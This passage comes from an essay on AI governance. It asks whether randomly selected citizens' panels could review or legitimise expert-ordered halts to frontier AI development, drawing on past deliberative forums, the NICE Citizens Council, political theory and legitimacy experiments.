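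Secret evidence would add to the difficulty. The climate evidence was public, so it did no harm for every member to have a host and often a translator in the room. If the evidence behind a halt included an unrepaired software flaw, several hundred people in about fifty countries would see it, and no single court could punish all of them for leaks. The United States would have good reason to refuse such a review on those grounds alone. A global assembly could more safely set the terms of a halt in advance than review a particular ruling.

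### Independence and its price

Advocates would say that such a body should not depend on acceptance by Washington and Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) described the 2021 project's aim as building citizen power "that is independent of institutional power". If governments chose the members or could veto the result, the assembly would be one more negotiation between states. Patel and Wilson add that power over AI is already exercised globally, beyond the control of any electorate. Landemore and Tang's credible witness also depends on the assembly's independence.

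The argument is sound on membership. But the 2021 assembly was independent of governments partly because none had asked for it, which also meant none had to listen to it. It also had no power to obtain documents. That did little harm when the evidence was a published climate report, but it would severely weaken a review of a halt to AI development.

The assembly was not fully independent either. Six of the ten people in its central group were based in Europe, three in Africa and one in Asia, while 85% of the members came from Africa, Asia, Latin America and other parts of the developing world. The money came through people who already had good relations with funders. Some local facilitators said they had little say in the main decisions, and there was no independent board to hear complaints. A Chinese official who wanted to dismiss a verdict could cite these facts, as could an American official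 who disliked European regulation.

*Where next for global climate deliberation*, a paper that builds on the 2021 assembly, argues for giving citizens' deliberation an institutional role in climate governance, partly to counter vested interests. Governments could do this without choosing a panel's members or witnesses. They could agree to pay into a fund they don't control, give the panel the evidence it asks for under agreed safeguards, and respond publicly to its verdict by a fixed date. South Korea's president promised in advance to respect his panel's verdict, and a global panel on an AI halt would need the same promise from at least the United States and China.

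## Can a lay panel judge evidence about AI?

Even a panel given all the evidence behind a halt would have to make sense of it. A halt ruling would depend on test results that most people have never seen and that specialists may dispute. Since 2023 several organisations have asked ordinary people to learn about AI and give their views, so there is some direct evidence of how well they do this.

### The AI panels held so far

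The two exercises that most resemble a citizens' assembly took place in Belgium and Switzerland. Belgium convened its panel while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, and the presidency described the exercise in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, hosted the Swiss assembly and organised it with the University of Geneva. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses, 734 people answered a survey about AI, and the 40 members came from the 177 who offered to attend.

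Meta, the owner of Facebook, has run bigger and shorter forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which uses the same kind of deliberative poll as the Korean reactor panel. One was about chatbots (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2024), and a 2024 forum was about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025). In November 2025 one group discussed AI glasses, and 503 people in India and the United States discussed agents in a forum that Meta held with companies including Microsoft and PayPal (Meta, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, 2026).

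The oldest exercise was closer to an elaborate survey than to a mini-public. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, had Americans rank pairs of statements online about making AI safe. OpenAI had agreed beforehand to consider the results and respond, according to the group's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). Six of the 1,000 participants later met the company, but the others never discussed anything as a group.

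| Exercise | Size and length | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project, June 2023 | 1,000 Americans, online over two weeks | What matters most in making AI safe for the public | A ranking of 136 statements, with understanding AI and regulating it at the top |
| Meta, October 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries, one weekend | How chatbots should treat users | Ratings of 38 proposals |
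| Belgium, February to April 2024 | 60 people, three weekends | How AI should develop in Europe | Nine key messages |
| Meta, November 2025 | 319 Americans | Who should control AI glasses | 85.5% wanted users to decide when the glasses record |
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 people, four days | Open: members chose the issues | 20 proposals, including a federal AI office |

None of these organisers asked about a halt, a capability trigger or a contested test result. An October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that make decisions about work, housing and health care, did not cover these topics either. The poll included 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

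The Belgian members came closest to proposing, on their own initiative, a halt to AI development. They suggested that Europe should be able to force companies to remove AI systems from its market if someone misuses the technology or a company breaks European rules. This would not stop anyone from training such systems. In Switzerland, 63% of the survey's respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, yet none of the assembly's 20 proposals deals directly with that danger.

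In the American ranking exercise, the organisers removed statements they could not act on, such as one that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". That made sense for a project meant to produce tests for language models, but it left participants who wanted AI development to stop with no way to say so. Among specific risks, participants ranked misuse highest. By contrast, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 272 AI experts in late 2025 put dangerous capabilities among the likely sources of the five most severe harms over the next five years. The two exercises used different lists more than two years apart, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, a panel that sets its own agenda may never discuss a halt unless somebody asks it to.

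### What members learn

The best measurements of learning come from the forum on AI glasses, where the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gave participants multiple-choice tests before and after the event.

| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| What "frontier AI" means | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1% | 60.3% |
| What a language model's "hallucination" is (a false statement that it presents as fact) | 38.4% | 55.0% |
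| How AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| What kind of data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |

People learned vocabulary much better than they learned how the technology works. The gain on the last question is small enough to be chance. Even the larger gains may be partly due to people seeing the questions twice. This can't be checked because the report gives no matching scores for the control group, which took the surveys without attending.

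Still, participants in the Meta forum had come to discuss glasses, and the organizers did not try to teach them how a model learns. The Korean panel, which had a month to study one subject, more than doubled its score on factual questions. A panel reviewing a halt would probably do better than the Meta forum if its briefing focused on the test in dispute.

The Belgian organisers, by contrast, deliberately left out how AI works, reasoning that the members' expertise was "social and human, not technological". Members watched demonstrations of 15 applications instead. This suited a broad question about AI in society, but some members felt they knew too little. One agreed with a key message but abstained because he felt he could contribute very little to the debate. Another thought the group did not know enough to make the economic system a separate item. Even so, the members' average rating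 of whether people drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues rose from 3.8 to 4.4 out of 5. Their confidence grew without technical teaching, so a panel's own confidence would be a poor measure of its competence.

### When the experts disagree

Someone can understand a technical term and still be unable to judge which of two specialists is right about a test. The panels on AI offer almost no evidence on whether lay people can make that judgment. In Meta's forums, competing experts answered questions, but participants then rated policy proposals, and nobody asked them to settle a disputed fact.

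Condorcet's jury theorem shows that a large panel magnifies any small advantage or handicap its members have, provided they judge independently. Suppose two experts disagree and each of 100 members has a 55% chance of backing the one who is right. A majority will then back the right expert about 82% of the time. If each member's chance is only 45%, that falls to about 13%. In practice, members who hear the same witnesses tend to be wrong together, so adding members helps less than the theorem implies.

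Whether a member's chance of being right is above 50% depends on what he or she can base a judgment on. Someone who can't follow the argument will judge the witness instead, perhaps by credentials, manner or employer. In the Swiss survey, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. If a university scientist and the developer's engineer disagreed about a test, many members would probably believe the scientist. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it would mislead them whenever the engineer was right. Similarly, the South Australian jury doubted the commission's facts partly because it was suspicious of the government.

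### Citizens on values, experts on evidence: the NICE Citizens Council

One way around the problem is to leave technical disputes to experts and ask citizens only about values. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to pay for, has tried this. Its expert committees weigh the clinical evidence, but refusing a drug also involves a value judgment, such as whether a health gain matters more when the patient is very ill. In 2002 NICE set up a Citizens Council to advise on such questions, according to its *25 years of helping to get the best care to people fast*.

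NICE's Citizens Council had 30 members, who served for three years, with a third retiring each year. They were to meet for three days twice a year at £150 a day and would have no say on individual treatments. *NICE proposals for citizens council condemned by patients* (Gulland, 2002) reported that patients attacked the Council as a "toothless tiger".

In January 2008 NICE asked the Council whether NICE should take the severity of a disease into account. If so, the committees could weigh severity alongside the evidence on cost and effectiveness, or NICE could build severity into the quality-adjusted life year, its measure of how much longer and better a treatment lets people live. According to NICE, the Council voted 24 to 2 in favour of considering severity.

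NICE's board assessed the Council's reports and decided how to use them, according to iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016). The Council's views then fed into a guideline called *Social Value Judgements*, which the expert committees used when they considered particular treatments. NICE said the Council "does not directly input into NICE's guidance".

An expert body that rules on AI could work under a similar guideline, which might include the acceptable ratio of false alarms discussed earlier. A number would help because, as the severity vote shows, telling a committee to take severity into account doesn't tell it how much weight severity should get. An expert body told only to "take false alarms seriously" could justify almost any ruling.

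The Council is weaker evidence that a lay panel could review a ruling, because it never reviewed one. NICE has since moved on to a programme called NICE Listens, according to Atkinson and Sheard's *The public and patients*. For one project in 2021, NICE held workshops on health inequalities with 28 members of the public. In May 2025 it commissioned a new dialogue on disease severity, 17 years after the Council's vote. The Social Agency, which ran the dialogue, acknowledged that 10 hours of contact time over nine weeks was relatively short for such complex issues. Even a panel that deals only with values has a lot to learn, and an AI guideline would need fresh answers more often than every 17 years.

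### A finding, a dissent and a rebuttal

A panel reviewing an actual halt would face questions of fact and value together. Suppose a body of nine experts orders an interim halt because a model broke into 7 of 20 well-defended test systems without human help. Seven put the chance of serious harm at 30% if work continues. The other two dissent and put it at 4%, because they think a hint in the testers' instructions led the model to the flaws.

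The developer agrees with the dissenters about the hint. It adds that its safeguards would block nearly all such attacks, that the halt is delaying medical research, and that the chair of the expert body used to advise a rival company.

| Question | Can the panel answer it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Is this much risk acceptable, given what the halt costs? | Yes | A plain account of the possible harm and of who loses from the halt |
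| Did the experts follow their published procedure? | Yes | The procedure and the minutes |
| Did the majority hear the dissenters properly? | Yes | The dissent, the majority's reply and a hearing with both |
| Should the chair have stepped aside? | Yes | The chair's declared interests |
| Did the hint make the test invalid? | No | A repeat of the test without the hint |
| Would the safeguards hold? | No | Outside testers who try to break them |

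The objection in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, that assemblies shouldn't diagnose technical incidents, applies to the last two rows. But the panel doesn't always need to settle them. Suppose the panel or an earlier assembly had decided that a halt is justified whenever the danger is above 10%. If the dissenters had put it at 15%, both camps' estimates would support the halt, and the panel could confirm it without knowing who was right about the hint. With the dissenters' estimate at 4%, the verdict depends on that dispute.

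The panel could then keep the halt for a few weeks while testers neither camp had chosen repeated the test without the hint. If the model broke into six systems again, the dissenters' objection would look weak. If it broke into one, the majority would have to explain why it still believed in a 30% danger. Most people could understand either result if the experts had agreed beforehand on what each would mean. Otherwise the losing side would find fault with the new test too.

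Testing would not settle every dispute. Experts might agree on how many systems the model broke into and still disagree about what that implies for real hospitals or power grids. Although the panel can't determine which forecast is right, it can decide what should happen while they disagree, because that is a choice about who should bear the risk of a mistake.

The assembly should vote on procedure separately, just as the Irish ballots separated their questions, so that a developer could not win permission to restart by embarrassing the experts. The chair's previous job might be a good reason to replace the chair, but it would not change the fact that the model broke into seven systems.

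### Evidence that members cannot safely see

In the example so far, members can see all the evidence, even a working attack on an unrepaired flaw. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who see such evidence. If each member had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63% with 100 members and about 10% with 10.

The organisers could therefore vet a few members and show the evidence only to them. Vetting takes time, so they would have to vet people on a reserve list before any halt. Vetting also gives the government a way to remove people. If the checks rejected people with family abroad more often than others, the panel would be less representative than one chosen by lottery alone.

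A small group is also a poor substitute for the full panel. If 60 of the 100 members would find the evidence convincing, a random 10 of them would lack a majority for that view more than a third of the time. It would be better if the ten told the others what they could about the evidence and everyone voted.

Most members can decide whether a risk is acceptable without seeing the dangerous details. They need to know that the attack worked, how much help the model had, and what the attack could damage. A summary can cover this without explaining how to repeat the attack. But if the experts who ordered the halt wrote the summary, they might play down their own doubts, so the dissenters and the developer should be able to attach objections.

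In many secret hearings, the accused person can't see the evidence. Here the panel would be unable to see it, while the developer would usually know more than anyone else about what its model can do. A summary that both the experts and the developer accepted as accurate would therefore deserve a good deal of trust. The developer's agreement would be a weaker check where testers had withheld their questions to stop it from training the model on them.

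An independent advocate with security clearance could read the whole file, including what the members' summary leaves out, put the members' questions to the experts and report back. British courts use special advocates in some national security cases to represent people who are not allowed to see the evidence against them. An AI panel's advocate would instead work for the panel, and could answer narrow questions such as whether a second team got the same result. The members would then depend on one person's competence and honesty, and few people have the technical skill and no ties to any laboratory. The panel could at least choose its advocate from a list that both sides had accepted.

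The law could also require the expert body to publish the file once it was safe to do so. Experts would then have a reason to write the summary carefully, because outsiders would one day compare it with the evidence. This wouldn't work for evidence that never becomes safe to publish, such as instructions for making a dangerous pathogen.

### Who could steer the members

Members of the AI panels tended to leave with a better opinion of AI. Stanford researchers compared opinion in ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025. In each sample, the share of people who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose after deliberation, by 1 to 12 points. In Belgium, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and the Swiss members also reported a more favourable view.

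Some of this shift could be learning, since people often fear what they haven't tried. The setting may also have contributed, because the Belgian members began with demonstrations of useful applications and Meta was asking about products it sells or might sell. A similar shift in a panel on a halt would move it towards the developer's side, though a panel that spent its weekends on a frightening test result might well move the other way.

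Choosing the witnesses is the simplest way to steer a panel, even with good intentions. In Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center organised the assembly and paid for part of it. Marcel Salathé, from the centre, gave the opening talk on how AI works and spoke again on the second day. Members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, and they may have been right. But members can judge only the witnesses they hear, and may not notice if the organisers left out a particular critic.

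In an assembly on a halt, the experts, the dissenters and the developer could each name some witnesses. Members could call others and see a list of those the organisers had turned down. These rules would balance the parties to the dispute but do less for people outside it, such as hospital managers who would have to deal with the effects of a cyberattack.

Lobbyists would also try to reach the members directly. If a panel of 100 were split 55 to 45, six people changing their minds would reverse the result, and a halted laboratory could afford to spend a lot on winning them over. The organisers could keep members' names secret until the verdict, forbid private contact and require members to report any approach. A secret ballot makes bribery less attractive, because members can't prove how they voted. These measures would not stop a developer from advertising to the whole country, which might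 be lawful during a halt.

AI systems could make lobbying of panel members cheaper and more effective. Experiments have found that text written by language models can be at least as persuasive as text written by people. Panel members might be harder to persuade than the people in those experiments, because they would hear opposing arguments over several weekends. But they would spend far more time at home than in session, and many would probably ask a chatbot to explain the evidence, possibly one made by the company whose model they were judging.

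Organisers have already used AI in small ways to help run panels. Stanford's AI-assisted platform moderated the glasses forum, managing the speaking queue and nudging quiet participants. One in five participants agreed that it had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. More than half had used a chatbot that could answer only from the briefing materials. In Belgium, the organisers tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could summarise the discussions, and its summaries largely matched the facilitators' notes but missed a few details. Such omissions might matter a good deal if the panel were deciding whether OpenAI could resume training.

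The Swiss members deliberated without AI, and a panel considering a halt could do the same during its sessions. Between sessions, the organisers could offer members a chatbot restricted to material that both sides had checked. It could use a model from a company with no stake in the outcome, and the organisers could record its answers for both sides to inspect. Members would then have less reason to use other chatbots, though they still could.

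The organisers could also poll members privately at the start and end of each session. If opinion moved mostly between sessions, something outside the room would be influencing the members, though the polls couldn't show whether it was lobbying, a chatbot or the news.

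## Does a citizens' panel make a ruling more legitimate?

Even if a panel followed the evidence, kept lobbyists out and confirmed a halt by a clear majority, an engineer whose project had stopped might still ask why a hundred strangers should decide for her. She may doubt that the panel has any right to decide, which is a question for moral and political argument. Or she may refuse to accept the verdict. The panel then lacks perceived legitimacy, which researchers can measure with surveys.

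Public support for a ruling may not match its legitimacy, because people sometimes support an order that nobody had the right to give and resent a lawful one. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, argues that neither surveys nor the opinions of political scientists can settle whether people ought to defer to a panel. Surveys still matter for a halt, because a ruling that half the country thinks was rigged may not survive the next election.

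### Deferring to strangers

Lafont's book *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) makes the best-known case against giving panels power. She argues that a panel is a shortcut around the public, because everyone outside it has to obey a decision that other people thought through. She objects to rule by experts for the same reason. *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, a review of the book, lists majorities, experts and the randomly selected as the three groups to whom she thinks people should not defer blindly. If she is right, a panel that confirms an expert ruling to halt AI development just gives engineers a second body to defer to.

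Replying to her critics in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020), Lafont calls deference politically blind when a person has no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would reach themselves with the relevant information, as when a voter picks a candidate by tossing a coin. Someone who knows nothing about export controls but backs a party because it shares her values is not deferring blindly, even if she turns out to be wrong about the party. Briefing the panel better therefore does not meet the objection, because the engineer may know that the members spent four weekends on the evidence and still not know whether they care about a delayed medicine as much as she does.

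Lafont also thinks people can't adopt a verdict as their own without knowing the reasons for it. A majority might approve of gene editing in human embryos because it thinks the technique is harmless, or because it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. Someone who hears only the result can't tell which of her other beliefs to revise. A panel might likewise confirm a halt because it believed the experts' estimate of the danger or because it disliked the developer. Separate votes on each point, like those on the Irish ballots, would show outsiders which reason the panel had.

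The objection is weaker when the vote is lopsided. If the members resemble the population and vote 80 to 20 to keep a halt, someone who has never thought about the subject can expect that, after the same hearings, she would have had about an 80% chance of voting with the majority. Lafont denies that outsiders have more reason to identify with a panel's majority than with its minority. Yet she accepts the political theorist Robert Goodin's example of a citizen who follows majority rule because a mathematical proof has convinced her that it will get her what she wants more often than any other rule would. Lafont agrees that this citizen isn't deferring blindly, and following an 80-to-20 panel for the same reason looks very similar. The argument doesn't apply to people who already know that they belong to the minority, such as the engineer.

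### Equal chances, and an elected check

Landemore's *Open Democracy* (2020) takes nearly the opposite view. She argues that in any large society some people have to decide for others, so what matters is who gets the chance to decide. Elections favour people with money, connections and confidence, while a lottery gives everyone the same chance. Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024), in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, describe her as wanting panels to at least partly replace institutions such as parliaments. An essay critical of her view, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, reports her suggestion that AI could help run panels on a rolling basis, so that a large share of the population would take part.

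An equal chance of being selected matters more when there are many panels. In a country with 50 million adults, one panel of 100 gives each adult a 1 in 500,000 chance, and halt rulings would presumably be rare, so there would be few panels. The engineer could fairly reply that her chance, though equal to everyone else's, was practically zero.

Elected politicians could supply some of the missing control. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, suggests pairing any chamber chosen by lot with an elected house, so that the public could follow a proposal and try to influence it before it became law. This mainly addresses the worry that decisions would take the public by surprise, and the post admits that Lafont means more than that. But if parliament could overturn a panel's verdict on a halt, voters who disliked the verdict would at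 least know whom to vote out.

### The panels Lafont would allow

Lafont supports three uses of panels, which she calls contestatory, vigilant and anticipatory. A movement already fighting a policy could use a panel's findings to challenge the majority. A panel could give voters facing a referendum the main facts and the best arguments on each side, and the voters could then make up their own minds. On new or uncertain subjects, a panel could work out the main considerations before most people had formed a view.

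Setting the terms of a halt in advance fits the anticipatory use well if a legislature and the public then debate the panel's proposals. An audit fits the contestatory use because critics of the experts could take its findings to parliament or the press. Prior ratification fits none of the three uses because the panel's vote would take effect without anyone outside the panel having considered the matter.

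Lafont's argument is harder to apply to a panel that reviews a halt after it has begun. She accepts that some institutions need real power, and she defends courts that can strike down laws. She contrasts secret ballots with court rulings, which give the losing side specific reasons it can use to reopen the argument later. A review panel would probably vote in secret too, but it would be closer to a court if it published the majority's and minority's reasons and allowed a new review when new evidence appeared.

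Her concern is partly about scale. In a 2015 article (abstract reproduced in Equality by Lot's *Lafont*, 2020), she argued that generally using panels to shape policy would make the whole democratic system less legitimate. *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), which she wrote with the political theorist Nadia Urbinati, is a book-length attack on plans to hand lawmaking to people chosen by lot. One panel that meets only when experts have stopped an AI system is a much smaller change, though its supporters would surely cite it as a precedent when they proposed another.

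### Publics that outlast a panel

The Knight essay instead objects that panels leave out organised conflict. Parties, unions, churches and campaigns teach people what they have in common and how to bargain. They also give losers a reason to accept defeat, because a group that loses this year can hope to win later. If a panel disbands after its vote, a patients' group that lost a case about a halt would have nobody left to persuade.

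The essay's example is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. The weight it gives to a patient's age or medical history can determine who lives. Doctors and scientists dominated the early arguments but later had to share the discussion with patients and donors' families. The participants took a decade to agree on a version most of them could accept.

This is a good model for arguing about capability triggers, because hospital managers, security researchers, laboratories and patients' groups could meet year after year. But a decision on whether to end an interim halt can't take a decade. Organised publics also favour groups with more resources to organise, and a frontier laboratory can send more lawyers to every meeting than a rural hospital can. A lottery can select people whom no group has recruited. The essay gives citizens' juries "an important subsidiary role",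 and suggests that longer-lasting assemblies would do better than brief ones because members would develop shared interests. A longer-lasting panel might resemble the standing safety jury that Vergne proposed.

### What people think when they lose

People who like a decision tend to think the process was fair, so the useful evidence comes from people who dislike the decision. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reports an online experiment with 1,309 Irish citizens in which the decision went against every participant's preference.

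Participants first said whether they supported a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, paid for by higher taxes. Each then read about an imaginary decision on the plan. A third read that no citizens' assembly had been involved, a third that an assembly had recommended what they wanted, and a third that it had recommended the opposite. Half read that parliament made the final decision, and half that voters made it in a referendum. The decision always went against the participant's view, so the researchers could compare people whom both parliament and an assembly had opposed with people whose assembly had sided with them but been overruled.

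| What participants read | Fairness of the process (0 to 10) | Willingness to accept the decision (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament decided, with no assembly | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Change if an assembly met and the decision followed its advice | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Change if an assembly met and the decision went against its advice | +0.5 | +0.1 (could be chance) |
| Change if voters decided instead of parliament | +1.5 | +1.2 |

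An assembly whose advice prevailed raised acceptance by 22% of a standard deviation, a real but modest effect that would move a typical participant from the middle of the group to just above 58% of it. The gain was slightly larger, at 0.8 points, when parliament made the final decision, which is closer to how a halt would work, but the difference from the referendum cases could be due to chance.

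Almost all of the benefit came from people who distrusted politicians. Those who rated their trust at 6 or more out of 10 thought the process equally fair with or without an assembly. Germann and colleagues found no sign of the stronger effects they had expected among people who thought the subject important or held firm views. That is mildly encouraging for a halt, since it suggests that people who follow the subject closely would react about as much as everyone else. But none of the participants had a job or a medical treatment that depended on the result.

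The participants' poor recall is another reason for caution. A few minutes after reading, 22% could not correctly say whether an assembly had been involved, and a third of those who had read about one could not recall its advice. The results held among the roughly 40% who remembered everything. But many people would never hear of a real panel, and most who did would learn of it from a headline.

Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, ran twelve experiments in the Netherlands and Sweden with 5,352 participants in all. In every experiment, participants thought a process that involved citizens was fairer than a decision by representatives alone, even when they disliked the outcome. One scenario, described in the paper's appendix, asked Dutch participants to imagine that their municipality planned a reception centre for 150 Syrian refugees, a subject on which people usually have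 strong opinions. Germann and colleagues report effect sizes similar to the Dutch ones for an assembly whose advice prevailed.

Werner and Marien argue that panels should be compared with how governments decide now, rather than with an ideal of how citizens ought to behave. For a halt to AI development, the right comparison is still unclear. A panel might seem much more legitimate than a company's private decision, but add little legitimacy to a ruling by a respected scientific commission that held public hearings. None of these experiments included an expert body, so they measure how much legitimacy a panel adds to politicians' decisions, which may differ from what it adds to expert rulings.

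### When nobody follows the advice

Germann and colleagues found no evidence that overruling an assembly made people angrier than never holding one. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022) found that it did in a parallel Belgian experiment on transport policy. Some participants read newspaper-style articles about an assembly of 50 citizens, chosen by lot, whom the Flemish government had asked how to spend an extra €10 million on transport. Depending on the article, the government adopted both, one or neither of the assembly's two recommendations. Other participants read that the government had decided without an assembly. Compared with this last group, political support was higher when the government adopted both recommendations and lower when it adopted neither.

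The difference could come from what the researchers measured. The Irish study measured whether losers thought the process was fair and would accept the result, whereas the Belgian one measured support more broadly, including support for the government. A person may accept a decision and still think less of the ministers who asked for advice and then ignored it. The Belgian sample also overrepresented older, educated and politically interested men, who may be more sensitive to a panel being ignored. Either way, a government that convenes a panel without intending to listen to it gains little and may lose support.

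Partial adoption did less damage than outright refusal, according to Germann and colleagues' account of the Belgian results. That could tempt a minister who receives ten conditions for a restart to keep only the convenient ones. But neither study tested what happens when a government softens a recommendation, ignores a panel completely, or overrules one panel after another.

### What people want a panel to be

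In 2022, Goldberg and colleagues used conjoint experiments to study what kind of panel people in the United States, Ireland and Finland would support. Participants compared imaginary panels that differed in several features at once, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. The three countries differ a good deal in political trust and in experience with panels, yet the results were almost identical. People found panels moderately attractive but were very reluctant to let them make binding decisions or work independently of existing institutions. They preferred large panels and large majorities.

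Participants were more open to powerful panels if they had taken part in one, or if they distrusted politicians and trusted their fellow citizens. Even then, most wanted panels to advise or complement elected bodies. Fewer than 5% had ever served on a panel, so this evidence mostly reflects first impressions.

Combined with the Irish experiment, this creates a problem for anyone designing a review. People don't want a panel's verdict to bind the government, but they credit the panel mainly when the government follows it. South Korea's president dealt with this by promising in advance to respect a recommendation that had no legal force. A law could do something similar for a halt by requiring parliament to vote openly if it wanted to depart from the panel's verdict, so that the panel's advice would normally stand without being binding.

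Who sits on the panel matters too. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in *How minipublics can help democracy* that people outside a panel support it and its conclusions more when they see the members as "people like them". Lafont, who discusses the underlying study, points out that this phrase means more than ordinary people. Study participants wanted members who shared the trait most relevant to the subject, and they also wanted members from the opposing camp. She takes this as a sign that people think only some of the members speak for them, which gives them little reason to trust whatever the majority decides.

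When a panel considers a halt, people may care more about whether its members share their experience of AI than their age or region. A nurse whose hospital had suffered a cyberattack and a programmer whose work depended on the halted model might each look for a member in the same position. Quotas for opinions on AI and for its use at work would probably help such people see themselves in the panel more than another quota for education would. The link between seeing oneself in the members and supporting the panel is also only a correlation, and people who already approve of panels may be more likely to see the members as like them.

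### What gap a panel would fill for AI

Many Americans want AI development to slow down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, by Fox News, CBS News, Quinnipiac University, AP-NORC and The Economist.

| Poll | Date | Answer | All | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 54% |
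| CBS News | September | Companies should stop (12%) or slow down (43%) | 55% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac | September | Companies should stop (30%) or slow down (47%) | 77% | not published |
| AP-NORC | September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 54% |
| The Economist | October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 59% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls took place about a week apart, yet two and a half times as many people chose "stop" in the second. Quinnipiac asked about stopping or slowing "until their safety can be evaluated", which makes a stop sound temporary and sensible. Differences in the pollsters' methods may also explain some of the gap. A halt ruling would also be temporary and tied to safety, but it would apply to one system rather than the whole industry. A majority for slower development is therefore weak evidence that the public would back any particular halt.

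The polls give a rough idea of how many people would dislike a halt. In the CBS poll, 44% wanted companies to keep their present pace or speed up, compared with 19% in the Quinnipiac poll. Some of those who only wanted a slowdown would presumably oppose a complete stop too. A panel would have to get these people to accept the ruling, and the Irish results suggest that it would win over a few of them, mostly those who distrust politicians.

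How much legitimacy a citizens' panel can add depends on who orders the halt. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set guardrails for AI. If that is right, an independent expert body would begin with more trust than a minister or a chief executive, and a panel would have less to add. It could add more to a halt ordered by a cabinet member, as the AI Kill Switch Act would allow. But trust in the experts might not last through a dispute in which they closed a popular service, and a confirming vote from ordinary citizens might help most then.

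Rose, who worked on Meta's public forums, makes the larger claim that public participation in policy rebuilds trust in general. He cites Audrey Tang's finding that trust rose in Taiwan from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, after the introduction of new digital tools and a change in how officials communicated. Taiwan also changed its governing party in 2016 and had unusual success against Covid-19 in 2020, so those reforms are unlikely to explain the whole rise. Rose's argument that the public should set priorities and experts should work out how to meet them doesn't depend on the Taiwanese figures.

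### How often chance would decide

Any claim that a panel speaks for the public also depends on the luck of the draw. Suppose that 45% of the public would back a particular halt if everyone had the same chance to learn about it as the members. Most informed people would then want the halt to end. In a random panel of 100, the expected number of members who back the halt is 45, with a standard deviation of

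√(100 × 0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 5.

If 45% of the public supports a halt, a randomly selected panel of 100 would back it about 13% of the time, because the 51 votes needed are only a little more than one standard deviation above the expected 45. A panel of 1,000 would need 501 votes. With 450 expected and a standard deviation of about 16, the chance of that is less than 0.1%.

A higher threshold changes both kinds of error. The table compares requiring a simple majority to continue a halt with requiring 60% of the votes.

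| Informed public | Panel's mistake | Size | Simple majority needed | 60% needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% back the halt | Keeps the halt | 100 | 13% | 0.2% |
| 45% back the halt | Keeps the halt | 1,000 | under 0.1% | almost never |
| 55% back the halt | Fails to keep it | 100 | 18% | 82% |
| 55% back the halt | Fails to keep it | 1,000 | under 0.1% | 99.9% |

The 18% is higher than the 13% because it includes ties, which happen almost 5% of the time in a panel of 100. Under the 60% rule, a small panel almost never keeps a halt that most of the public opposes, but it usually ends one that most of the public supports. A larger panel doesn't help, because it only measures more accurately that 55% support is below 60%. Whether ending such a halt is an error depends on whether the law is meant to follow the majority or to require more than a majority.

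If the law instead required 60 votes out of 100 to end the halt, the figures would be reversed. A halt backed by 45% of the informed public would survive 82% of the time, and one backed by 55% would end only 0.2% of the time. Choosing between the two rules is another value judgment that citizens could make in advance.

Sampling error is a separate reason to want a wide margin. The usual 95% margin of error for a panel of 100 is about 10 points, so an outsider can be confident that the public would agree once the vote reaches roughly 60 to 40. For this reason, the Korean committee decided to follow the majority only if the gap was larger than the sampling error. Sampling error also supports the preference for large majorities that Goldberg and colleagues found, even if few of their participants reasoned this way. A law could treat a result between 40% and 60% as unclear and hand the decision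 to a second panel. If 45% of the informed public backed the halt, pooling the votes of two panels of 100 would cut the risk of a wrong majority from 13% to about 7%.

Quotas make real panels slightly more reliable than the random samples in the model when the quota traits are correlated with people's opinions, but discussion usually makes panels less reliable. If a panel of 100 sat in fixed groups of ten and votes within each group had a correlation of 0.1, the panel would carry about as much information as 53 independent voters, and the 13% would rise to about 21%. Reshuffling the groups would reduce this effect.

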